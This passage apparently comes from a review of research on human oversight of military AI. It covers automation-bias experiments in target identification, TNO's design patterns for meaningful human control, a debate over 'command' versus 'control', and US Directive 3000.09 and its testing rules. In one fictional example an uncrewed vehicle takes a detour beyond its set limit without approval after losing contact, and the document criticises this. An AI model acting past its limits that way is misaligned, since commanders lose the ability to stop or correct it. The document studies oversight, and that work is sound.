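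The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of cases) than when it was not (4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. (These rates come from the paper's text. Its tables give much higher overall rates for both groups, though the cadets' rate is still well below the public's.) Considering an adviser's testing record is generally sensible, but in this experiment it could not help the cadets find the wrong advice, because both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often.

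*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes five earlier civilian experiments by Carragher and Hancock, in which people matched faces with help from a simulated recognition system. When the system was more than 90.5% accurate, its help improved people's performance, but people and the system together still did worse than the system alone. People overturned some of its correct decisions and failed to fix its errors.

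### Searching sonar images for mines

Naval researchers Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied target identification in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*. They recruited 41 active-duty personnel with formal training in searching sonar images for threats on the seabed, and analysed results from 36. Software highlighted likely threats, but it missed some and marked harmless objects. The participants stayed awake for more than 24 hours. They did one session without the software while alert, and three with it as they grew more tired.

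Participants' accuracy in detecting threats held steady across the sessions with the software. But as they tired, their confidence became a less reliable sign of whether they were right, and they trusted the software less. In this job, commanders use operators' confidence ratings to help decide what to send to confirm or destroy a suspected threat. A tired operator could therefore pass on a false identification as confidently as a true one. The experiment does not show whether the software protected people from the effects of fatigue, because nobody searched without it while tired.

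Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested whether telling people the software's false-alarm rate would be a remedy on a similar task. Seventy people from a Canadian university looked for mines in sonar images. In one set of images, the software drew a box around a supposed mine in 12% of the images that had none. In another set, it did so in 24% but missed fewer real mines, so it was right 83% of the time in both sets. Half of the participants learned the false-alarm rate before each set.

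Participants who knew the software's average error rate trusted it more. They were also about equally ready to report a mine in both sets, whereas the others reported mines more readily when the software did. But knowing the rate did not make them any better at telling mines from other objects; an operator can use an average error rate to judge how often to doubt the software, but not which boxes to doubt.

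The software did little to help these participants once they had some practice. They averaged 84% correct in their second set without it, compared with 81% and 82% with it. When it gave more false alarms, they were significantly worse at telling mines from other objects than in that unaided set. However, the participants were students, and half their images contained a mine. Naval operators may search an entire dataset and find none, which makes it harder to stay alert and could change how they treat a false alarm.

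### Uncertainty, explanations and time

The experiments above mostly changed how people saw the machine in general, through its manner, testing record or error rate. To reject a particular wrong identification, an operator needs information about that case, but few experiments have tested whether providing it helps.

*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness* (2025) comes closest to testing whether people reject a wrong identification. It studies aided target recognition, in which software proposes an identity for each object on a commander's map. The researchers compared two ways of showing how uncertain each identity was: a label beside the object that gave the probabilities, and a dot that users had to hover over for details. They paused a simulated operation at decision points to test what users understood. The label gave the highest situation awareness, probably because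 users did not have to look for the probabilities.

This finding about layout is useful, but it comes from a small sample and only two designs. It does not show that the label helped people reject wrong identifications, because a commander can know that a target's identity is doubtful and still act on it. The label may also make commanders warier of correct identifications, as the confidence ratings did with students in the Australian vehicle-choice research.

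None of these identification experiments varied whether people saw an explanation or evidence against the machine's answer. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to engage critically with a machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The civilian fact-checking experiment that withheld the model's verdict and showed its evidence is consistent with the review's findings, but its participants did not have to identify a target in seconds.

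A common proposal is to have operators make an independent judgement before they see any advice. The drone and aircraft experiments did not test this, because all participants answered first, leaving no group without a first judgement to compare them with. In the drone experiments, most people abandoned their first answer when the robot disagreed, so committing to an answer is not enough. It might still help if the operator also recorded the evidence for that answer, or if a second person had to resolve the disagreement.

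Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate for a set time before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. They cite a civilian experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust among people planning healthy meals. For a Patriot crew with one minute to decide, even a short delay could use up the time they need to check with another unit. A delay would do less harm where commanders review a proposed target hours before an attack.

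The evidence on time limits is also thin. In the nine-country experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer on an algorithm's advice in the harder rounds, but those rounds differed both in the time allowed and in how much of the aircraft was hidden. The opinion article *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) describes research on civilians at the Wharton business school. Users followed an AI assistant's wrong answers about three-quarters of the time, and a 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds of doing so. Tripling the odds would raise a rate of 75%, for example, to 90%.

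### Volunteers and trained crews

The results of the drone and aircraft experiments may not generalise to military operators, because the participants were students and online volunteers. They had a few minutes of instruction, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures and call for tests with people who have the relevant expertise. The West Point results strengthen this objection, since people with some military education were misled about half as often as the public on the same task.

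But other features of military work may have the opposite effect. Crews have to decide quickly and while exhausted, and in the Navy experiment fatigue weakened even trained operators' sense of when they were right. Training doesn't always make people more critical, either. The West Point curriculum teaches cadets about the limits of AI, but the Army had trained the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado to react fast and trust the system. The effect of real consequences is also unclear. Higher stakes led participants in one of the Australian experiments to reject more wrong advice, but the Patriot crew believed they would be killed if they waited.

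The advice in the drone and aircraft experiments was also wrong about half the time, which no armed force would accept in a fielded system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A trained crew might therefore be better than volunteers at spotting a wrong label, but miss more of them after months of correct ones. The volunteers' results don't show whether crews would do better or worse. A more informative test would give qualified crews an occasional wrong label among many correct ones, and vary their training and the time they have.

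The table sets out what researchers have tested so far, with civilian substitutes marked.

| Remedy or condition | Who was tested | Effect on wrong advice | Effect on correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judgement before advice | Students, online volunteers, the public in nine countries and cadets | Unknown, because everyone gave one | Unknown, for the same reason |
| Less humanlike machine | 423 online volunteers | Slightly fewer reversals overall (65% against 68–69%) | Included in the same figures |
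| Describing the adviser as still in testing | The public in nine countries; 236 cadets | Less switching overall | Included in the same figures |
| Military education | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | Cadets switched to it less often (8.3% against 18.2%), but the cause is uncertain | Unclear, because of how the trials seem to have been counted |
| Telling users the false-alarm rate | 70 university participants | No improvement in telling mines from other objects | No improvement in telling mines from other objects |
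| Probabilities in a visible label | Small sample of users | Better situation awareness; effect on rejection not established | Not established |
| General confidence rating | Students choosing vehicles (civilian) | More rejected when confidence was lower | More rejected when confidence was lower |
| Evidence without the machine's verdict | People checking facts (civilian) | No loss of accuracy where the model was wrong | Higher accuracy where the model was right |
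| Explanations or contrary evidence | None of these identification experiments | Untested | Untested |
| Forced deliberation or advice on request | People planning meals (civilian) | Less overtrust | Not given by Holbrook and colleagues |
| 30-second time limit | Users of an AI assistant (civilian) | About three times the odds of following it | Not given by Gupta |

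## Dutch research on designing for meaningful human control

In the target-identification experiments, a machine gave an answer and a person could reject it. Researchers at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied research, start earlier, by asking which decisions a machine should leave to people and when people should make them. They base their work on meaningful human control, the requirement that people have enough understanding, time and authority to be responsible for a use of force. Governments and academics have debated this requirement for about a decade without agreeing on what engineers should build to meet it. TNO has developed design methods to meet it and tried some with soldiers, but the experiments in which its researchers measured people's control took place in a simulated hospital.

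### Three principles

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) starts from three principles. Human control should guide every phase of a project, from first analysis to last evaluation. Human control depends on the people, the machines, how they interact and the setting, so nobody can establish it by inspecting the machine alone. Several people exercise it over time. The commander who plans a mission, the officer who briefs it and the soldiers who carry it out each narrow or redirect what a machine will do.

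People can exercise control before a difficult situation arises (prior control) or while it is happening (real-time control). Beforehand, they have more time to think but know less about the situation. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend settling as much as possible in advance and leaving last-minute changes to people who can see what is going on. Their example is Goalkeeper, a naval anti-missile system that can fire by itself. Crews use that mode only in open water against fast incoming missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. The main human judgement is where and when to switch the mode on. In 2003, Patriot crews used an automatic mode while many friendly aircraft were overhead, which made the same kind of prior decision much harder to justify.

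Under TNO's definition of meaningful human control, people make all the moral decisions, although machines may carry out decisions that people have already made. A moral decision is any decision that affects human values such as safety, privacy or physical integrity. This covers much more than firing a weapon. Software that labels contacts as friendly or hostile also raises moral questions, because someone may later shoot at a contact based on its label.

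The boundary between making a decision and carrying one out is harder to draw. A guided torpedo carries out a decision the crew made at launch, but an uncrewed vessel ordered to neutralise anything it classifies as a threat has to interpret its order. Van Diggelen and colleagues leave such cases to expert judgement. Their definition is also very broad, since almost anything a robot does near civilians affects some value, even if it is only the privacy of the people it films.

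### Diagrams of who decides

TNO uses team design patterns to turn the principles into choices that an engineer can discuss. These diagrams show who does what in a team of people and machines, and when a task passes from one to the other. Round figures stand for people and angular ones for machines. Each figure holds up a block representing its task, coloured red if the task is morally sensitive and blue if not.

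Van Diggelen and colleagues illustrate the patterns with a surveillance drone that finds civilians in the area it is searching. Flying low allows a thorough inspection but intrudes on the civilians' privacy. In one pattern, the operator watches the flight, notices the civilians and takes over the choice of height. In another, she decides before take-off that the drone may not fly low over civilians, and it follows that rule. In a third, the drone detects that the situation is sensitive and passes the decision to her. A fourth gives the drone a computational model of morality and lets it choose the height, but the technology for this is immature, and some critics think this approach is incompatible with human control.

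Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) have worked on a firefighting version of the third pattern, in which a software agent makes the less sensitive decisions and passes the more sensitive ones to a person.

The diagrams are useful because they expose questions that a phrase like "human in the loop" leaves open, such as who has to notice that a handover is needed. Van Diggelen and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern supports control without guaranteeing it, and that the team or its organisation still has to make sure a handover does not surprise people.

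### Soldiers and robot dogs in a block of flats

The researchers tried their approach in an early design project for the Dutch Ministry of Defence. In their scenario, a United Nations mission is trying to restore peace in a fictional country when an explosion damages a block of flats. Nobody knows whether it was an accident or an attack. One military team searches for victims, while another covertly gathers intelligence on possible attackers and tries to prevent a second explosion.

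Each team has three soldiers on foot and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots with cameras, heat sensors, microphones and speakers. The researchers gave the robots the abilities they expected such machines to have in about eight years. The robots can move around and recognise objects without constant supervision, but they cope with the unexpected less well than people do. They look for victims and check for signs such as bleeding. Soldiers make any arrests and remain responsible for deciding whom to treat first. The morally sensitive decisions include how far to invade residents' privacy, how much danger the soldiers should accept to protect civilians, and when to give up speed for care.

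In this first round, the researchers did not commit to a pattern. They ruled out only those that gave robots some moral reasoning, because they wanted the soldiers to face the dilemmas. The table shows how five of TNO's patterns, including one the researchers ruled out, could apply to a robot searching a flat. The interface needs are inferred from the division of work, since the project had not reached that level of detail.

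| Pattern | In the flat | What the soldier's interface would need |
|---|---|---|
| Robot advises, soldier decides | The robot finds two injured residents and suggests whom to treat first | The images and readings behind the suggestion, and what the robot could not see |
| Soldier monitors and takes over | The robot searches until a soldier sees that it is about to enter an occupied bedroom | A live view, a quick way to stop the robot, and enough warning to understand the scene |
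| Team sets rules beforehand | The team bars the robot from occupied bedrooms before it goes in | A way to set limits and to preview what the robot would do in different situations |
| Rules beforehand, with a final human decision | The robot follows the rules but waits at the bedroom door for a soldier's decision | The rule, what has changed since the team set it, and the time left to decide |
| Robot recognises a sensitive situation and hands over (ruled out in this round) | The robot stops when it detects a resident and asks what to do | An alert that gives the reason for stopping, and a record of similar cases it did not refer |

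Each pattern can fail in a different way. A soldier who monitors five robots that rarely need her input will probably stop watching closely. Rules set beforehand protect residents only in situations the team thought of. When the robot is responsible for recognising sensitive situations, its worst error is missing one, because the soldier then gets no alert and sees nothing she could reject.

Eight soldiers then walked through the mission on a treadmill in virtual reality. Several said control mattered to them, but they did not want to constantly approve robot actions. They felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they could not tell what it was doing. They also found it hard to be sure that a robot they could see was not hostile. The researchers added requirements to limit communication and to show each robot's location and activity. These requirements can conflict, although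 a map that updates quietly and interrupts only for decisions might satisfy both. The map would not help once the network failed, which was one of the situations the researchers wanted to explore.

A week later, the soldiers returned for a workshop based on value-sensitive design, in which designers ask people what they value in a situation and treat conflicts between those values as design problems. The soldiers valued safety, justice and privacy in the mission; accuracy and reliability in the robots; and trust, training and accountability in working with them. One soldier would always put care before speed. Another thought that troops who wanted to avoid all risk should have stayed at home. The soldiers expected to gain trust in the robots slowly and lose it quickly.

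They also raised practical problems. A camera 70 centimetres above the floor can miss things that a standing person sees from 180 centimetres. A robot cannot handcuff anyone, and an enemy who spots a robot will expect soldiers to follow. The researchers responded with possible requirements that robots stay near soldiers and not be used on missions that depend on silence.

This work applies human-centred design while changes are still easy to make, a stage that Hawley complained Patriot's developers had missed. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend including civilian representatives in this kind of analysis, but their account of the workshop mentions only military participants. Residents might have ranked privacy differently from the soldiers who would search their homes. The virtual mission produced comments on how much control the soldiers felt they had, but no count of how often they noticed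 a robot's mistake.

### Twelve experts describe control

To use the patterns, a design team must agree on which blocks to colour red. A 2025 study by researchers at TNO and in Australia suggests that this may be difficult. Between March and May 2024, they interviewed twelve experts for about two hours each. Four worked in human factors, four in engineering and AI, three in philosophy and one in the military.

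The experts considered eight systems:

- an ordinary car
- the remotely piloted Reaper drone
- a munition that circles until it detects a particular radar
- a tiny drone that kills a person it recognises by face
- a robot that takes instructions through a language model
- a robot that behaves like a human teammate
- a self-spreading computer virus
- an agent that spreads disinformation

The interviewers presented three systems at a time and asked which two were alike and how they differed from the third. An expert might pair the radar-seeking munition with the face-recognising drone because people control both before launch, while a crew controls the Reaper throughout its flight. This comparison produces the construct "timing of control", which runs from "prior" to "continuous". The expert would then rate all eight systems on it from 1 to 5. The technique lets experts use their own concepts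 and gives researchers numbers they can compare.

The experts produced 156 constructs. The researchers merged 111 of them into 17 common ones, of which autonomy, destructiveness, timing of control and physical embodiment came up most often. No common construct came up in all twelve interviews. For each pair of experts, the researchers also divided the number of constructs both used by the number at least one of them used. The average was 0.18, where 1 would mean identical lists.

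Experts who used the same construct sometimes rated the systems very differently on it. They disagreed most about team membership, trust, moral sensitivity and training. The disagreement about moral sensitivity is a problem for the patterns, which depend on that judgement. Some experts thought unreliable face recognition made the killer drone highly immoral, while others saw no fundamental difference between the drone and the radar-seeking munition. Some liked the robot teammate because it kept people closely involved, but others worried that people could give it overly broad instructions.

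The researchers used the common constructs to draw a design map with three layers. The top layer holds what the mission requires, the middle layer the designer's choices, and the bottom layer the consequences. Lines show which items affect which. In the covert half of the search-and-rescue scenario, for example, the robots would have to limit their radio signals. They would then need more autonomy, and soldiers would know less about what the robots were doing. A designer who followed those lines would see early on that a live video screen could not be the main means of control.

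The map shows what a choice is likely to affect but not which option is best, and the researchers did not test whether designers make better systems with it. The vocabulary is a starting point for discussion, because the twelve experts included only one from the military and the researchers decided which constructs meant the same thing.

### Measuring control in a simulated hospital

TNO's most direct attempts to measure control used medical triage, the sorting of patients by priority, during a simulated pandemic. The task resembles some military decisions because people must choose quickly and cannot help everyone.

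In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) asked experienced ambulance nurses to work with a software agent and describe what they were thinking. The nurses felt in control when they soon saw the consequences of a decision. When the consequences came much later, they felt less control and less responsibility. This is a warning about prior control, which by design separates the decision from its effects. The agent could also explain itself, for example by showing how confident it was or why it had preferred one option. The nurses made little use of the explanations during the task but afterwards called them useful, so a designer who had only interviewed them could have concluded that the explanations worked. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect that the nurses made little use of them because of time pressure or too much trust in the agent.

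Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) ran a more structured experiment with 21 people from outside medicine. Each participant played a doctor who had to place 16 patients, with three intensive-care beds and six ward beds. Participants first worked alone, then worked with an agent in three arrangements, in random order. The agent gave advice, took over the patients the participant assigned to it, or sorted all the patients by itself after receiving instructions.

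The researchers divided control into three parts:

- *Subjective control* was how much control participants said they had, and whether they still agreed with a sample of their decisions.
- *Normative control* was the share of decisions that a medical expert considered consistent with the triage guidelines.
- *Moral control* was how closely the decisions matched the participant's own views on whether age, gender, marital status or profession should count.

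When the agent only gave advice or sorted only some of the patients, participants felt more engaged, exercised more control and followed the guidelines better. When it sorted all the patients alone, they felt less moral strain than in any other condition. Moral strain was measured with statements such as having to make choices they would be reluctant to make in real life, so the lower strain may simply mean that participants no longer felt the decisions were theirs.

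The results show that how people and software divide the work can affect control, at least among civilians in a simplified task. They are weaker evidence about oversight, since the normative score, like overall accuracy, can be high just because the agent is good. Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge this, calling compliance a weak measure of control. The moral score has a similar flaw. In the two arrangements where the agent made decisions, it had a model of the participant's stated values, so its choices could match those values even if the participant checked nothing.

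Another exploratory triage experiment came closer to measuring whether people catch an agent's errors. The agent gave sound advice in one condition and biased advice in the other, and the researchers examined whether participants corrected the bias. The data suggested that participants may not have had enough control to do so.

NATO researchers Boardman and McNeish instead list the conditions for control. Their paper, *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, describes six dimensions, each a matter of degree. A person needs freedom to choose among the available actions, the means to change what the system does, and time to do so. The person also needs to understand the situation, understand the system, and be able to predict how it will behave. The list is a framework for assessing systems, and as with the design map and the robot patterns, no experimental results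 support it yet.

### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) object to the goal of meaningful human control. They treat it as a form of supervisory control, which in war needs a communications link that an enemy can jam and slows down machines whose main advantage may be speed. They also think it fits poorly with how armed forces assign responsibility, which is through command.

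Hepworth and colleagues propose to treat machines more like subordinates under mission command, a philosophy that many Western armed forces share. A commander states the purpose of a mission, the limits and the result she wants, and her subordinates work out how to achieve it. They accept that a machine cannot return a commander's trust, but think she can have enough confidence in it to delegate within limits.

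Their fictional example is an uncrewed vehicle that evacuates an unconscious soldier during a battle. It offers the commander three routes, and she picks one partly covered by trees. She tells it to put concealment before speed, and to notify her with a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time. Dust makes the vehicle visible, so it slows down. This adds 2–3% to the journey time, which is within its limits. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves once she hears about it.

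Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative a good human subordinate would show. But the limit failed in the first situation it was meant for, and the commander approved the detour only after the vehicle had started it. Her order did not say whether to wait for an answer or what to do without a connection. The detour seems sensible here and the casualty was stable, but if the vehicle had misjudged the route or the danger, she could not have stopped it.

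The best reply to the criticism is *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025), which one of the critics, Hussein Abbass, helped to write. It describes five patterns, and only the first two, in which one person or a group directs the machine in real time, need constant contact. In the third, a person gives the machine precise instructions beforehand, and in the fourth, a person gives it a goal and lets it choose the actions. The fifth is true teamwork between people and machines, which the researchers consider beyond current technology. The fourth pattern is close to a commander's intent. If the commander had added "if you cannot reach me, take the most concealed detour", the vehicle's behaviour would have counted as prior control.

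Researchers still disagree, mainly about prediction. For goal-based control, van Diggelen and colleagues require the person to foresee the conditions the machine may meet and understand it well enough to predict how it will act in them. They consider the face-recognising killer drone insufficiently controllable because an operator probably could not predict how it would treat bystanders or lookalikes. Hepworth and colleagues think prediction may not always be possible, and would instead shape the machine's choices with constraints and preferences. Their approach allows more ambitious uses, but gives the commander less reason to be confident in any particular decision. It also requires the machine to interpret the commander's intent, and they acknowledge that researchers have not yet defined or measured machine understanding.

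Neither the advocates of control nor the advocates of command have tested their concept against the other. The choice of word makes little difference to an interface designer, who either way has to show the commander which limits she has set, what the machine will do at those limits and what happens if the link fails.

### When the operator lacks time or authority

Under TNO's definition, people make a decision only if they have enough time and information, so an interface cannot give meaningful control to someone with too little time. Command has the same difficulty. The commander in the evacuation story is under fire beside a burning vehicle, but manages to compare three routes and see how changing the speed and sensor settings would affect the risks. With only ten seconds, she might have taken the first route the vehicle listed.

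Designers can sometimes move the decision to someone who has more time. Goalkeeper's crew cannot assess each incoming missile at length, but a commander can decide in advance where the automatic mode is acceptable. Tighter classification criteria might have saved the Tornado in 2003 without requiring more from the Patriot crew in the final minute. In such cases, people may control the system even though the operator at the screen does not, so the operator's approval should not count as a safeguard.

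An operator may instead lack the authority to stop the system. A display can show who has that authority and connect her to that person, but this works only if the person answers faster than the Air Force did when Patriot units needed its permission to fire. Under mission command, her commander could give her the authority in advance, if the commander is willing to accept the consequences when she stops the system wrongly.

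Hawley's "warm body" at Patriot's controls is an example of what Boardman and McNeish call "nominal human control", in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy. That person may also become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a failure they could not have prevented. A team using TNO's diagrams could look for this problem by writing beside every red block who decides, how long they have and what happens if they refuse.

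## Rules and tests for military interfaces

TNO's diagrams are optional, but armed forces can also make interface requirements binding through policy. The main American example is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It sets three requirements for the interfaces of autonomous weapons and weapons with some autonomous functions, but doesn't define how well an operator must perform for an interface to meet them. Separate testing rules give evaluators more detail on what to measure, but they too leave the pass mark to each programme.

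### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires interfaces that let operators make informed decisions about engaging targets. An interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", give "transparent feedback on system status" and provide "clear procedures" for activating and deactivating functions. An air-defence operator should therefore be able to tell what the system is about to do, whether it is in automatic mode, whether it has lost a sensor, and how to stop it from firing.

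Most of this wording dates from the original 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09*. The department amended it in May 2017 without changing the interface requirements, then revised them in 2023.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | "Readily understandable to trained operators" | Same words, with an example: the interface could show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take |
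| Feedback | "Traceable feedback on system status" | "Transparent feedback on system status" |
| Switching functions on and off | Clear procedures for trained operators | Unchanged |
| Explaining the technology | Nothing equivalent among the design requirements | Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources |

The new example in the first row describes the kind of warning that might have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown. Because it is only an example, a programme can meet the requirement in another way. The change from "traceable" to "transparent" may matter less. "Traceable" suggests a record that someone can follow back to its source, and "transparent" suggests something the operator can see at once, but the directive defines neither word.

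Scharre (2023), who annotated the changes, links the requirement in the last row to the department's ethical principles for AI and to deep learning, whose results are often hard to explain. The requirement refers to "relevant personnel", so a developer might satisfy it with tools for engineers and auditors without showing the operator anything new.

None of the three interface requirements covers whether the operator can tell that the system is wrong. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado might have had a display that met all three and still gave them no reason to doubt the missile symbol. The directive also has a broader rule that weapons must let people "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An evaluator could argue that an interface that hides errors breaks this rule, but would first have to decide what level of judgement is appropriate.

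The 2023 version appears to still be in force in December 2026. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for an update to that version's definitions, and the department does not seem to have published a replacement since.

### Systems the directive covers

The directive applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected, but their software may identify possible targets, alert the operator to them and rank the ones she has selected. The interface requirements therefore apply when a missile battery's own software labels an aircraft as hostile and leaves the operator to decide whether to engage it.

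However, the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". The department's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the equipment, services and people needed to make them self-sufficient. Suppose the same labelling software runs in a distant headquarters, where officers choose targets from its list and pass them to whichever unit is free. Its owner could argue that it is a planning tool and the directive's duties begin with the weapon. A critic could answer that no attack would happen without the list, so the software is part of the weapon's equipment. The directive does not settle this, although a wrong label could lead to the same attack either way. The question affects much of the targeting software in use in 2026, including the Maven Smart System.

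The strictest check applies to most new autonomous weapons, which three senior officials must approve before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials verify that the interface meets the three requirements and that the programme has demonstrated that people can exercise judgement with it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews. So are supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only equipment, not people, as targets. Patriot's automatic mode against missiles would probably qualify for this exemption. Exempt weapons must still meet the interface requirements, but officials in the ordinary procurement process check them.

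The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in urgent cases, though the waiver clause does not mention the interface requirements. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the directive an inadequate response to the weapons' legal and ethical risks.

### Turning the requirements into tests

The requirement that a display be "readily understandable" is too vague to test. One evaluator might try the display on 20 veteran operators, on a quiet morning, in a scenario they know. Another might try it on newly qualified lieutenants in the tenth hour of a shift, with 50 tracks on the screen. The display could pass the first test and fail the second, even if both evaluators reported honestly. To make the results comparable, the requirement has to name the users, their tasks, the conditions and the error rate that commanders will accept.

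For the air-defence operator, a test might read: "Officers in their first three months in the post, late in a shift and with 50 tracks on the screen, can say whether the system will fire if they do nothing, and are wrong less than 5% of the time." The table gives a possible test for each of the directive's requirements. The numbers are examples because the directive gives none.

| Requirement | Test | Example of a pass criterion |
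|---|---|---|
| Readily understandable | Freeze a realistic exercise without warning, then ask what the system will do if the operator does nothing and what she has to do | No wrong answers in 59 trials |
| Transparent feedback on status | Change the system's mode, cut off a sensor or freeze a track while operators are busy, and record whether they notice | Operators notice at least 95 of 100 changes within ten seconds, and never miss a change to a mode that can fire without approval |
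| Clear procedures to activate and deactivate | Order operators to abort an engagement, and in a separate run to disable one function and restore it, with the usual noise and protective gloves | Every operator aborts while the interceptor can still be stopped, and nobody switches on a function by accident |

If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row would be 0.95 to the power *n*, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 59. An evaluator who sees 59 correct answers and no mistakes can be 95% confident that the error rate is under 5%. If she allows one wrong answer, she needs 93 trials. A 5% error rate may be far too high when the question is whether a weapon is about to fire, but showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a mistake. The calculation assumes independent trials, and six officers who answer ten questions each provide less evidence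 than 60 officers who answer one each.

An interface could pass all of these tests even if its operators never caught a wrong label. The evaluator therefore needs a fourth test, in which she mixes wrong labels with correct ones and counts how many of each the operators reject.

### What American testers have to measure

The Department of Defense comes closest to requiring this fourth test in its rules for operational testing, in which typical users try a system under realistic conditions. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), one of the department's information centres, instructions and manuals set requirements for programmes, while guidebooks advise on how to meet them. The department's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) is a manual, so its procedures are binding. It directs testers of AI-enabled and autonomous systems to evaluate usability, how well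 users can predict and interpret what the system does, and whether they can "recognize and react to unexpected" behaviour in time to prevent a bad outcome.

That last item is close to the kind of oversight the error interception rate measures, but the manual sets no minimum rate and does not require testers to plant errors when a system makes few of its own.

The manual covers more software than the directive because it applies to AI-enabled systems in general, not only to weapons. A separate program that recommends targets would fall under it. But the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error, until the department has mature ways to test them. A target-recommending assistant built on a language model could therefore fall outside both documents.

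Earlier in development, a programme can still change its interface cheaply. The Department of Defense's 2020 test instruction, in an extract on human systems integration (Department of Defense, 2023), requires actual operators to run complete missions in a controlled setting so that testers can collect data on the interface before operational testing. Hawley found that Patriot's development lacked this kind of trial. By 2025, CSIAC's slides listed a future instruction on developmental testing, so the requirement may change. The Department of Defense's guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) also recommends testing human systems integration and calibrated trust early, and warns that programmes that skip these tests may face costly rework.

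### Testing operator and machine together, and testing them again

Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, propose treating the operator as part of the system under test. Their paper summarises a session at an international conference on military AI in Seoul, so it argues for an approach without giving a worked-out procedure. Helmer points out that many systems rely on a person to fix the machine's errors, but testers generally do not check this assumption effectively. They also often ignore cases where a person overrules a machine that was right.

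The paper suggests that an AI system with 95% reliability could do worse in practice than one with 90%, if operators of the first struggle to fix its errors. Suppose operators reject 2% of correct outputs from either system, but catch 20% of the first system's errors and 70% of the second's. By the accuracy formula given earlier, the first system and its operators get 94.1% of cases right, and the second system and its operators get 95.2%. An armed force that tested only the software would choose the first system, even though the second is more accurate in use.

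Helmer and colleagues also want testing to continue as long as a system is in use. Boardman would repeat the tests whenever the setting or the way people use the system changes, in the field if necessary. Conroy notes that developers may keep updating AI after deployment. She would adapt established methods, such as eye tracking and reports of fatigue and overload, to monitor people using it on operations.

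Evaluators can easily overlook the need to retest operators when an update improves the software. Suppose a new model cuts a classifier's error rate from 5% to 2%, but most of the remaining errors now involve civilian helicopters instead of small drones. An automated test would show only the improvement. Operators who have learned to double-check drone labels could miss the wrong helicopter labels. The evaluator would have to plant wrong helicopter labels in a test with operators to see whether they catch them.

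American rules already require some retesting. The directive requires programmes to test changes to a fielded weapon, using automated tools where feasible, to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The manual also tells programmes to set criteria in advance for when a fielded system needs new operational tests. Neither document calls for new trials with operators after every change of model.

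Such trials would be expensive. Testers can run software through huge numbers of cases, but Helmer and colleagues expect to find at best tens of people to test most systems. Simulated operators would help, though nobody has validated a simulation that could replace real ones. If a model changes every few weeks, a programme would probably have to save full trials for large changes and use short sets of planted errors for the rest. This is better than assuming old results still apply, but short trials could easily miss a moderate fall in the interception rate.

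AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and may keep a memory of earlier work, make it harder to know when the system has changed. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They note that an agent with a memory may behave differently from one week to the next even if nobody has installed an update. They suggest specifying the conditions under which test evidence expires and naming someone to be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. They also warn that an operator's presence does not prove oversight. Their review does not cover how to test whether people can supervise such agents, partly because testers first need a stable record of the agent's performance to judge whether operators rely on it appropriately.

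### Who checks

In the United States, each armed service's test organisation runs operational tests, and a Pentagon director reviews the plans and reports of the largest or most sensitive programmes. Much of the Pentagon's broader policy on responsible AI has less force. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The policy encourages monitoring after deployment, but officials from three of the ten did not know whether their projects would be monitored. The director of the audit noted that the policy was a memo, not an instruction. The office that helps projects follow it had filled only three of its ten posts.

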